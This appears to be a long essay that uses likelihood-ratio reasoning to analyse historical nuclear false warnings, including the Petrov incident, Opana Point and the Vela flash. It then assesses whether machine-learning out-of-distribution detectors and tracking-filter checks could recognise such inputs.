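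Suppose the screen shows only five missiles. If 2 percent of real attacks and 40 percent of false alarms look like that, the likelihood ratio is 0.02 / 0.4, or 1/20, and the odds of a real attack fall to 1 to 20,000.

Three minutes after a reported launch from Montana, Soviet radars would detect nothing whether or not the attack was real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of an attack stay the same. Once the missiles should be visible to radar, detecting nothing is strong evidence against an attack. If working radars would miss a real attack 5 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1/20.

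A crisis raises the starting odds that a warning is real. At one false warning a year, the chance of one in a given week is about 1.9 percent. If the chance of an attack that week is 1 percent, the odds that a warning is real start at roughly 1 to 2.

| Evidence so far | Odds of a real attack, calm | Odds of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 2 |
| Only five missiles | 1 to 20,000 | 1 to 40 |
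| Radar silent after 3 minutes | 1 to 20,000 | 1 to 40 |
| Radar silent after missiles should be visible | 1 to 400,000 | 1 to 800 |

With exactly the same things on his screen, an officer who dismissed the warning after three minutes would be wrong roughly once in 20,000 times in the calm case and once in 41 in the crisis.

A crisis can also weaken the cue itself. In 1995, even a single missile was worrying because it could have been the start of a larger attack. If 20 percent of attacks in a crisis would begin with a handful of missiles, the ratio for "only five missiles" rises from 1/20 to 1/2, and the odds of a real attack after seeing five are 1 to 4. Petrov's best-known reason depended on his training being right about how an attack would begin. However, forces that are moving and exercising in a crisis may cause more false warnings, which would lower the odds that any one warning is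 real.

Petrov's later estimate of "50/50" is hard to reconcile with these numbers. If a count of five missiles was 1/20 as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, and it left him at even odds, he must have thought an attack 20 times more likely than a false alarm before he saw the count. He may have been that frightened, since the Korean airliner had been shot down less than four weeks earlier. More likely, he gave the count less weight than his interviews suggest, or said "50/50" to mean that he did not know.

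### Why overlapping cues count once

It is tempting to multiply a likelihood ratio for every cue on the list. That is correct only if the cues are independent once we assume that the attack is real, and also once we assume that it is not. In general,

P(A and B | attack) = P(A | attack) × P(B | A, attack)

and the same holds for a false alarm. The second cue counts only for what it adds to the first.

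According to Chatham House, Petrov doubted both that an attack would involve so few missiles and that it would come from a single base. If each cue alone were 1/20 as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, multiplying the ratios would give 1/400. But five missiles would probably come from one base in a real small attack, and five bright clouds in one satellite's view could easily lie over one base too. Once Petrov had counted five missiles, the single base added little evidence, so the combined ratio should stay close to 1/20. Treating the cues as independent would have made him overestimate the odds of a false alarm by a factor of about 20.

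### A real attack explained away at Opana Point

The cues that expose a false alarm can also lead people to dismiss a real attack. On 7 December 1941, two privates at an Army radar at Opana, on Oahu, detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor almost an hour before the bombing began.

The radar station was due to close at seven o'clock, but the men left the radar on because their truck to breakfast was late. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard*, Lockard, the operator, says that at about 7:02 he saw an echo so much larger than any he had seen on the set that he suspected an equipment fault. He checked, found nothing wrong, and concluded that the echo was a flight of some kind, 136 miles away. He and his colleague George Elliott telephoned the information center, where the switchboard operator had to find someone to take the report.

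He found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot. In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, given within weeks of the attack, Tyler says he had seen the plotting board in operation only once before and had "very little" idea of his duties. The plotters had left for breakfast. Tyler thought for a moment and answered, "Well, don't worry about it."

On his way to work before dawn, Tyler had heard a radio station broadcasting and taken it as a sign that B-17 bombers were flying in from the mainland, presumably because their crews could navigate by the signal. He was right about the bombers, which were due that morning according to the National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*, but the context cue still led him to the wrong conclusion.

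The base rate also favored him, because almost every echo was friendly. Lockard said that the radar usually picked up plenty of traffic after seven on weekdays, including patrols, practice flights and the Clipper airliner.

Tyler had a good explanation for an echo, but it also had to explain why this was the largest one Lockard had seen. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of an echo that large if the expected bombers caused it with the probability if an enemy raid did. Lockard recalled telling him the direction, distance and apparent size. But Tyler only suspected that the B-17s were coming, so he had no number of aircraft, arrival time or route to compare with the report. He also told the commission that the Navy usually kept its movements secret, so he could not check whether the echo came from friendly Navy planes instead.

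Tyler had attributed a hostile echo to friendly aircraft he was expecting. Context misled Soviet officers in the opposite direction on 1 September 1983, when they took the Korean airliner for an expected intruder and shot it down. According to Chatham House, controllers had been tracking an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane that was waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. When its track crossed the airliner's on radar, they lost the RC-135 and picked up the airliner. The fighter pilot following the airliner reported flashing lights, which were odd for a spy plane, but this did not alarm anyone on the ground.

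### The Vela flash and a mismatch between sensors

Disagreement between sensors is among the best-documented cues in the missile cases, but it can mislead when one sensor is faulty. This may have happened on 22 September 1979, when the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean.

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a double flash because its fireball is first transparent, then opaque, then transparent again. The second pulse lasts about 100 times longer than the first. The satellite had two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other, and both recorded a double flash.

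The White House appointed a panel of eight scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina of MIT, to assess the signal. They plotted one sensor's readings against the other's and compared the result with 12 earlier nuclear explosions. Two sensors about 30 cm apart should record nearly the same readings from a distant flash, so the points should fall along a narrow path. The points from the first pulse did, but those from the second strayed from it, which suggested something close to the satellite. The panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors.

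This reasoning depends on how often a real explosion produces such a mismatch. The panel wrote that the sensors had never behaved this way in earlier explosions, but Wright and De Geer (2017) argue in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the comparison could not support that claim. The plots of the 12 explosions stopped when changing background light began to disturb the readings, typically about a tenth of a second into the flash, so some omitted part of the second pulse. In a 1974 French test, the two sensors also diverged after about that time.

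From July 1972 to March 1978, a memory fault in the aging satellite also erased the second half of its recordings of nuclear explosions. After the fault cleared, the satellite detected one confirmed explosion before the September 1979 flash, but it was too weak to trigger the less sensitive sensor. So nobody had a recent example of how the two sensors recorded a real second pulse. Tests after the event showed background light disturbing the more sensitive sensor within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once within 2, while the second pulse of the 1979 flash had peaked at 53 milliseconds.

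Calibration with lasers and an on-board light source supported the panel, since it had shown both sensors working normally. But the laser pulse was a single peak lasting about a millisecond, so a sensor could presumably pass that test and still distort a longer signal.

Two other Vela satellites and two missile-warning satellites recorded nothing. This is weak evidence against a real flash, which may have been outside their view or under cloud. As when radar detects nothing in the first minutes of a missile's flight, the lack of a detection would be nearly as likely if the event was real as if it was not.

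Panel members changed their minds as evidence came in. One told the journal *Science* that they had begun at odds of 4 to 1 for an explosion and finished at 4 to 1 against, a shift that requires a combined likelihood ratio of 1/16. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the panel who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, told an earlier meeting that it was too soon to tell but that he would bet two to one on an explosion. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (Garwin, 2019), he writes that he stopped offering those odds after seeing the sensor plot and many of the satellites' other unexplained signals. He also describes a Defense Intelligence Agency official who would have counted any further data as support for an explosion.

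Wright and De Geer make a mistake of their own with probabilities. They ask how unusual the flash would be as one of the 83 unexplained signals in an earlier study. Of these, 39 were faint enough and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds:

39/83 × 3/83 ≈ 0.017

They conclude that such a signal should occur once in 5,000 events, or almost 1,400 years of one sensor's operation. But 0.017 is about one event in 59, or one in roughly 16 sensor-years at the observed rate. They seem to have divided 83 by 0.017 instead of dividing 1 by 0.017. The multiplication also assumes that brightness and duration are unrelated, although both might depend on how debris moved past the sensors. Their better evidence is that no other unexplained signal had a first pulse that matched an explosion's in both sensors.

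The companion paper by De Geer and Wright (2018) adds two pieces of evidence, radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep and underwater sound data, both consistent with a nuclear test in the southern Indian Ocean. Garwin praised their work but still held the panel's view. He thought the sound data could settle the matter, but the Navy's full report on them was still classified.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal* (2018), Leonard Weiss says that nearly all independent observers now deride the panel's conclusion. The National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) calls the debate open but sides with a test. A nuclear test is the better explanation on the published evidence, mainly because the panel's strongest cue came from a part of the recording that nobody could properly compare.

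Specialists still disagree about the signal four decades later, although the panel had months to study it. A duty officer with conflicting sensor readings has only minutes to decide which to trust.

### What five good endings can show

All five incidents in the table ended without an attack, but this is weak evidence that people reliably reject false warnings. Suppose officers misread each serious false warning with probability *p*. The chance of getting through five without a misreading is (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 95 percent if *p* is 1 percent and 59 percent if *p* is 10 percent. Five correct readings are therefore only 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Yet with one serious false warning a year, the lower rate would produce a misreading about once a century, and the higher rate about once a decade.

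Selection bias further weakens this record as evidence. If a false warning had led to a full nuclear war, few people would be left to record it, so lists like this one tend to include only false warnings that were caught in time.

Other cases are missing because nobody recorded or released them. The public did not know about the alarm of 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published records of it in 2012. According to Hart and Goldwater, the military kept no records before June 1980 of false data from failing computers or communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen could say only that it might happen two or three times a year. Some of the missing cases may have been frightening, but most were probably uneventful successes, so the omissions do not all make the system look better than it was. The thousands of routine conferences were also successes, though officers mostly faced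 easy cases in them.

The likelihood ratio also depends on P(evidence | attack), which has to be estimated from doctrine, exercises and missile tests because no modern warning system has ever detected a nuclear attack. At Opana Point, a rare case in which a warning system did detect a real surprise attack, the officer on duty dismissed the warning.

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has also studied nuclear risk, compares 66 years without nuclear war to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails. He suggests we can learn more by also looking at how each coin fell, since one that teetered before settling is a worse sign than one that dropped flat. For false warnings, this means asking how many checks failed before one worked. Barrett and colleagues take a similar approach in their mathematical model of accidental war. It uses fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that must combine to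 cause an accident.

### Luck, organization and human safeguards

American officials thought the record showed that people were a dependable last check. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Secretary of State Edmund Muskie gave the Soviet ambassador a similar assurance. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in a real sense "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the bad data the machines produced.

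Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged this confidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified archives. He compared two theories of how organizations handle dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that good organization can make accidents very rare. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) says its supporters look for the behavior and rules that cause accidents, and for changes that would prevent them. Normal accident theory holds that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, however careful the staff are.

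Sagan thought the alarms of 1979 and 1980 fitted the second theory. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that they could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time or if political tension had made officers more nervous. He also thought officials had persuaded themselves that the command system was "foolproof", and that they blamed a 46-cent chip or a wrong tape because that let them avoid asking whether the system was badly designed.

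Some evidence supported the officials. NORAD's officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that November's warning was false. This was their own account, given afterwards, but it agrees with Brown's report that people noticed discrepancies within sixty seconds. Also, no one came close to ordering a launch in any of these alarms.

But early doubts did not keep NORAD's fighters on the ground in November, or stop SAC from starting its bombers' engines twice in June.

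The State Department also told NATO allies in a cable that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, which Sagan found to be untrue. Marshall Shulman, the department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote at the time that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

Sagan's case rests partly on events that did not happen, and nobody can prove how officers would have behaved if a Soviet test had coincided with the false data. But a handful of peacetime successes is far too little evidence for Brown's claim of "no chance". Under the conditions in the crisis column of the table above, equally competent officers with the same evidence would face much worse odds. The available cues, such as the small number of missiles on Petrov's screen, also depended on luck.

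The argument continued after the Cold War. In *On the Brink*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, Sagan wrote that American policy too often appears to assume that accidents will not happen. Bruce Blair reviewed the same book in *Mad Fiction* (2014) and described firm presidential control of nuclear forces as part of an official narrative "for public consumption".

Despite their reassuring verdict, Hart and Goldwater expected more false alerts and worried about how the Air Force had organized the warning system. It had split responsibility for the sensors, communications, new equipment and data interpretation among four commands, which the senators called detrimental to good management.

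The senators recommended putting management under one commander, but keeping the job of judging whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it. SAC had a strong reason to believe a warning, because it would lose its bombers on the ground if it wrongly dismissed one. Everyone the senators asked agreed with the separation, though the senators found "little or no formal study" of the question.

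## Can a detector that sees only the sensor data recognise such inputs?

In 1983 the Soviet computer mistook sunlight for a launch and gave its warning the highest reliability rating. The rating presumably measured how well the signal matched a launch, and a signal can match a launch well without coming from one. Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have built detectors that try to measure how far an input is from a system's training data. These detectors work well on inputs that look very different from the training data, but much less well on inputs that look similar.

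A detector of this kind would probably have flagged the moon. It would have had little chance of recognizing the simulated attack of 1979. The sunlight and the Norwegian rocket would have been hard to recognize.

### Four ways to score an input

Anomaly detectors differ mainly in how they calculate an input's score.

The oldest approach uses a classifier's own confidence. A network that sorts radar tracks into missiles, aircraft and satellites produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits *f*₁ to *f*ₖ into probabilities that add up to 1:

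pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed flagging an input when the highest probability a neural network assigns to any class is low. Researchers still use this maximum softmax probability as a baseline. Its weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes the network knows, so no probability can go to "none of these".

The energy score uses the same logits without forcing them to add up to anything:

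E = −log Σⱼ e^(fⱼ)

Higher energy means a less familiar input. The difference shows in a small example with invented logits:

| Track | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary missile | 6, 1, 0 | 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.991 | −6.01 |
| Strange object | 2, −3, −4 | 7.389 / 7.457 = 0.991 | −2.01 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, which are the same for both tracks, so the network gives "missile" a probability of 99.1 percent in both cases. An energy threshold of −4 would flag the strange object and pass the missile. But a strange object can also produce large logits, and then the energy score fails to flag it too.

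Distance scores use the network's features instead, the numbers it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features *z* lie from the average μ of the nearest class, allowing for how the training data spread:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose the only two features are a missile's speed and altitude when its motor burns out, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Faster missiles usually go higher, so let the correlation be 0.9. For speed *x* and altitude *y* the formula becomes

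d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

A missile that is unusually fast and unusually high, at (2, 2), has d² = 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.2, or a distance of about 2.1. An object that is fast but low, at (2, −2), has d² = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, or a distance of about 8.9. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average. This score also avoids counting speed and altitude as two separate surprises, a mistake that would have overstated how certain it was that the 1995 rocket was a Trident.

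A nearest-neighbor detector makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It measures the distance from an input to its *k*-th closest training example. To set the threshold, engineers calculate the same distance for the training examples themselves. With 10,000 examples and a target of 1 percent false flags, the threshold is the 9,900th distance in ascending order. (A false flag, here, is an in-distribution input that the detector flags.)

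The last family of detectors doesn't use a classifier. Some compress each input *x*, rebuild it as x̂, and flag a large reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Others estimate p(x), the likelihood of the input under a model of the training data, and flag low values. But in 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that such models could give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. For example, a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers.

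*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example of how likelihood can mislead, in which a better model of the training data is a worse detector. In-distribution values follow a bell curve around 0, OOD values follow one around 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the in-distribution data rates values as less likely the farther they are from 0, so it rates an OOD value of 0.5 as more likely than an in-distribution value of −2. If we draw one value of each kind, this model rates the OOD value as less likely 85.5 percent of the time. A model centered far below 0 fits the in-distribution data very badly, but because it rates larger values as less likely, it ranks the pair correctly 92.1 percent of the time.

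### What the benchmark numbers mean

Those two percentages are values of AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the most common measure. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect separation gives 100 percent.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, so researchers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95 percent true positive rate. The term does not specify which inputs are the positives. If they are the OOD inputs, FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95 percent of OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues instead treat in-distribution inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses when its threshold passes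 95 percent of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better under both conventions.

Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Tests with lidar, which maps its surroundings with laser pulses, show how much this matters. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on driving scenes where people had placed unexpected objects on the road, including buckets, chairs and surfboards. A standard method that combines several networks had an AUROC of 91 percent on the validation scenes but an average precision of only 7 percent. Precision is the share of flagged points that belong to a hazard, and average precision combines it across thresholds.

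Suppose one lidar point in 1,000 belongs to a hazard. The combined networks had a false positive rate of 37 percent when they detected 95 percent of the positives (FPR95), which are presumably the hazard points. Only about one flag in 394 would then be correct. The researchers' own method, which learned from artificial bumps added to the road surface, had an FPR95 of 1.4 percent, so about one flag in 16 would be correct.

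That is a large improvement, but finding whole objects was harder. On the test scenes, the new method found 26 percent of the hazards as objects, no more than a simple score based on the largest logit did. But the published scores imply that about 40 percent of the objects the new method reported were real hazards, compared with about 1 percent for the simple score.

### Inputs far from the training data and inputs close to it

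Benchmarks usually separate "far" OOD inputs from "near" ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text:

| In-distribution images | OOD images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, handwritten digits (far) | 100% | 0% |
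| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | NINCO, other objects (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |

Handwritten digits are very easy to tell from photographs of animals and vehicles, but photographs of other objects are harder to separate. An FPR95 of about 60 percent would be useless to a warning center under any definition of the metric.

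In the ImageNet rows, near inputs are harder to detect partly by definition, so these rows are weaker evidence than they seem. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard ImageNet benchmark sorts its test sets into near and far by how difficult they are to detect, not strictly by what they show. The CIFAR rows do not have this problem because their test sets are sorted by image content.

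No single detector works best in every case. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image classifier that differed only in their training. The average AUROC rose with the classifier's accuracy up to 76 percent, the accuracy of the original version, and then fell slightly. The fall varied a lot between detectors, but it means that engineers who upgrade a classifier cannot assume that the old detector still works with it.

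The choice of score matters even more for time series, such as a radar track or a satellite's record of infrared brightness. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) used 158 public datasets, including heart traces, sound and motion recordings, and treated each in turn as in-distribution and the others as OOD. For OOD data of the same type as the training data, softmax confidence had an AUROC of about 55 percent, barely better than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same networks, reached 92 percent on single-channel recordings and 88 percent on multi-channel ones.

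On multi-channel audio, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 15 percent. This means that in about 85 percent of comparisons, the networks gave a higher top probability to out-of-distribution audio than to the kind of data they were trained on.

Lunardi and colleagues' own training method raised the AUROC for near out-of-distribution (OOD) recordings to 94 and 98 percent. With a threshold that passed 95 percent of in-distribution recordings, the detector missed 13 percent of near OOD recordings and 2 percent of far ones in the single-channel data. In the multi-channel data, it missed 6 percent of near OOD recordings and 3 percent of far ones.

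Even the "near" inputs here come from a different dataset, usually with different equipment or processing. This leaves traces that a detector can use, which would be missing if the same radar picked up a new kind of rocket. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the rocket case by holding back some classes from each dataset. Most of the leading methods did poorly, although those based on a network's deeper features looked more promising.

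### Radar pictures and sea clutter

Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground by combining echoes received along the path of a moving antenna. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained classifiers on simulated radar pictures of ten types of military target, with heavy random noise added. The researchers, most of them from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, set a nearest-neighbor detector to flag 1 percent of such pictures. They then tried it on other kinds. The ranges cover four of their classifiers:

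| Test pictures | Flagged | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated pictures with the same noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated pictures without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real pictures from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real pictures from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | not applicable |
| Pure noise | 100% | not applicable |

The detector flagged every input that was not a radar picture. For radar pictures, whether it flagged an input was a poor guide to whether the classifiers were right. It flagged many noise-free simulated pictures that the classifiers handled very well. The classifiers still got 8 to 24 percent of the real pictures from similar angles wrong when the detector passed them.

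The fourth row is the most worrying for missile warning, because the detector flagged nearly all of these real examples of familiar targets seen from an unfamiliar angle. A missile-warning detector would have no recorded nuclear attack to learn from and would have to rely on simulations and missile tests, so it might also flag a real attack as OOD.

Other radar studies show why one good result is not enough to rely on. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) describes a classifier trained to recognise five types of military target. Softmax confidence separated known from unknown targets fairly well in one set-up, but much less clearly when the unknown targets changed. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026), the best softmax result for ships of an unknown class was 74 percent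 when that class was fishing vessels and 5 percent for another class in the same collection. Both figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, which depend partly on how many ships of each class there were, so class size may explain part of the gap.

Inputs far from the training data are not always the easiest to detect. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) found that a basic radar classifier had the most trouble detecting the OOD images that differed most coarsely from its targets. After training with examples of outliers, the classifier detected those images almost perfectly.

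In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) use reconstruction error to find possible ships. They trained a network only on radar echoes from the sea surface, with no targets present, and flagged anything it reconstructed badly, setting the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. On one of two real recordings from the South African coast, combining this score with a standard detector allowed it to find targets 1 to 2 decibels weaker (about 21 to 37 percent less power). Without a correction for local sea conditions, however, the network did worse than the standard method.

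In this design, the OOD input is the target the operators are looking for. A missile-warning detector trained only on data from quiet days would likewise flag attacks as OOD, but its flag could not distinguish an attack from a strange false alarm. If it flagged 90 percent of both, a flag's likelihood ratio would be 1.

### Two objections in principle

Some researchers doubt that better detectors can solve the problem. In 2022, Zhen Fang and five colleagues asked whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can be learned in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several impossibility theorems about learning it in the "probably approximately correct" sense. This roughly means that, with enough training data, a method should get close to the best possible result in every case the theory allows.

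Suppose, for illustration, that in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that half of all the inputs a system will receive are OOD. If the OOD inputs all lie between 9 and 10, the best rule is to flag everything above 9, which misclassifies 5 percent of all inputs. If they all lie at 20, the best rule is to flag only inputs above 10, which misclassifies none. The training data contain no OOD inputs and are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help in choosing between the rules. Using the first rule when the OOD inputs lie at 20 needlessly flags the in-distribution inputs above 9, while using the second when they lie between 9 and 10 misses every OOD input.

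Fang also points out that some conditions of the theorems may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which OOD detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that some of the negative results come from too strong a requirement, uniform learnability, in which one quantity of data must be enough for every case. They show that several of these results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which lets the quantity depend on the case.

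If the OOD inputs in the example above begin at some unknown distance beyond 10, a detector needs more data to find the edge when that gap is smaller. Some amount of data is enough for any given gap, though no single amount is enough for every gap. This reply does not help when the OOD inputs lie between 9 and 10, among the in-distribution ones. A research rocket that flies like a Trident is much closer to that case.

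Li, Lu and colleagues make the more practical objection that neither a classifier's confidence nor its features measure whether an input came from outside the training distribution. Confidence measures how clearly the classifier favours one known label over the others, and the features capture whatever helps to separate those labels. They trained a network to separate airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training task hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 54 percent. Across 14 larger image models, confidence-based scores missed an average of more than 60 percent of out-of-distribution images at the threshold that accepted 95 percent of in-distribution ones.

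To find out how much of this a better score could fix, they trained an "oracle", a simple classifier that learned from the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. On a difficult set of near-OOD images, even the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC with the largest model they tried.

Engineers can change what the network learns. Lunardi and colleagues did this for multi-channel time series, and raised the AUROC on near out-of-distribution inputs (those similar to the training data) by about ten points over an ordinary network with the same kind of score. Li, Lu and colleagues agree that larger models with broader training usually do better, but found that errors on near out-of-distribution images shrank very slowly.

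Another approach is to add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. In one test, researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In a warning system, examples of the moon and satellites would probably help with a new satellite, but there is little reason to expect them to help with sunlight on clouds.

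The objection is strongest for near inputs, such as those that resemble a missile. It explains why the benchmark scores for these inputs are poor and why a better formula applied to the same features is unlikely to be enough. A detector that measures the wrong thing can still catch inputs that are strange by any measure, such as the noise and photographs in Rainey and colleagues' test.

### Eighty-six flags a day

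Suppose a sensor delivers one input every ten seconds, or 8,640 a day. A detector with a 1 percent false-flag rate would then raise about 86 false flags a day, one every 17 minutes. The actual rate may be very different from the intended one:

| False-flag rate | Where the rate comes from | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | a very strict setting | about 1 |
| 1% | a common target | 86 |
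| 1.3–1.6% | Rainey and colleagues, new data like the training data | 112–138 |
| 5% | the threshold that passes 95% of in-distribution inputs | 432 |
| 16–32% | Rainey and colleagues, real pictures after simulated training | about 1,400–2,800 |

If one OOD input a year could cause a serious false warning, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 31,500 inputs for each such input it caught. An operator would probably get used to these flags, as Thule's technicians did to yellow lights that usually meant nothing.

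To get only one false flag a month, the false-flag rate would have to be about 1 in 259,000. Engineers could check that rate with several months of recorded data, but such a strict threshold would also miss more OOD inputs, starting with those most similar to the training data.

It is more practical to run the detector only on inputs that are about to cause a warning. NORAD held 3,294 routine missile display conferences in 1983, so a false-flag rate of 1 percent would have meant about 33 false flags that year. But those inputs would all have looked enough like a missile to pass the first stage, which would have removed most of the far inputs and left the detector with the near ones it handles worst. A false flag would also do more harm at this stage, because it could cast doubt on a real launch.

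### Applying the methods to the four false warnings

Nobody appears to have run these detectors on data from the false warnings, so the following is a judgment based on what the sensors recorded and how the methods behave on other data.

The moon should have been the easiest input to catch, provided the detector used the right measurements. It approached Thule at about 0.1 km a second. If missiles in the training data averaged 6 km a second with a standard deviation of 0.5, the moon would be nearly 12 standard deviations too slow. It also took far too long to pass from one fan to the other. The apparent distance would not have helped, because the radar's timing error placed the moon within the normal range for a missile. A detector that received only distances and directions, one echo at a time, could easily have failed to flag it.

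The simulated attack of 1979 should not have stood out, since every score in this section gives the same result for an attack and a perfect simulation of one. Simulations are rarely perfect, and Rainey and colleagues' detector did respond to differences between simulated and real pictures. But it still passed 68 to 84 percent of the real pictures from similar angles, and nobody had a real attack to compare the 1979 simulation with. The simulation also ran inside NORAD's computers, past the stage where raw sensor noise might have shown that it was simulated.

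It is harder to judge whether a detector would recognise sunlight on clouds, partly because infrared missile warning seems to have no public OOD benchmarks. The closest comparison is a system that looks for exploding meteors in data from the lightning sensors on two American weather satellites. According to *An Automated Bolide Detection Pipeline for GOES GLM* (2021), reflected sunlight causes some of its false detections. The developers gave the classifier the distance from each flash to the point where the sun's reflection should appear. They could do this because they already knew about glint, so the method is more like the moon filter at Thule than a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

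In the Soviet case, the bright spots evidently resembled launches. The clouds around them may have been the better clue, but a classifier for missile plumes would probably learn to ignore clouds. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a related weakness in detectors using 11,355 images from three public datasets. Detectors were usually worse at catching subtle foreign marks that looked unlike the part of the image the classifier relied on, for example because they had a different color. A detector built on a plume classifier could therefore miss the part of the scene that showed something was wrong. A detector that followed each spot over several minutes might do better, since a plume moves and burns out, but checking for this requires adding a physical rule to the statistical score.

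The detector would most likely have missed the Norwegian rocket, because the rocket resembled a Trident so closely that its features would have fallen near the training examples. The detector might have flagged the rocket's nearly vertical path once the motor had burned out. But a Trident launched for a high-altitude explosion, the attack that Russian planners feared, might also have climbed steeply, and no radar had ever recorded such a flight either.

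## Can a machine check an input against physics, other sensors and its source?

A detector that scores only the sensor data would probably have missed the Norwegian rocket. Engineers can also check the data against how missiles move, what other sensors measured, and where the data came from. Together, these checks could have exposed the false alarms caused by the moon, the simulated attack and the faulty chip. The rocket would probably have passed all three, because it moved like a Trident, the Russian satellites were watching missile fields on land, and the radar data were genuine.

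### Predicting where the object will be next

A tracking filter keeps a running estimate of an object's position and velocity. After each measurement it predicts the next one, and when that arrives it calculates the difference, which engineers call the innovation. A large innovation means the object did not move as the filter assumed. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out the standard test for the Kalman filter, a widely used type:

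- innovation: ν = z − Hx̂
- expected covariance: S = HPHᵀ + R
- normalized innovation squared: Z = νᵀS⁻¹ν

Here z is the measurement and x̂ is the predicted position and velocity, which H converts into the quantities the sensor measures. P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the sensor's noise. If the filter's assumptions are right, Z follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each quantity the sensor measures. A correct measurement then has a 99 percent chance of giving a Z below 6.63 for one quantity, 9.21 for two or 11.34 for three.

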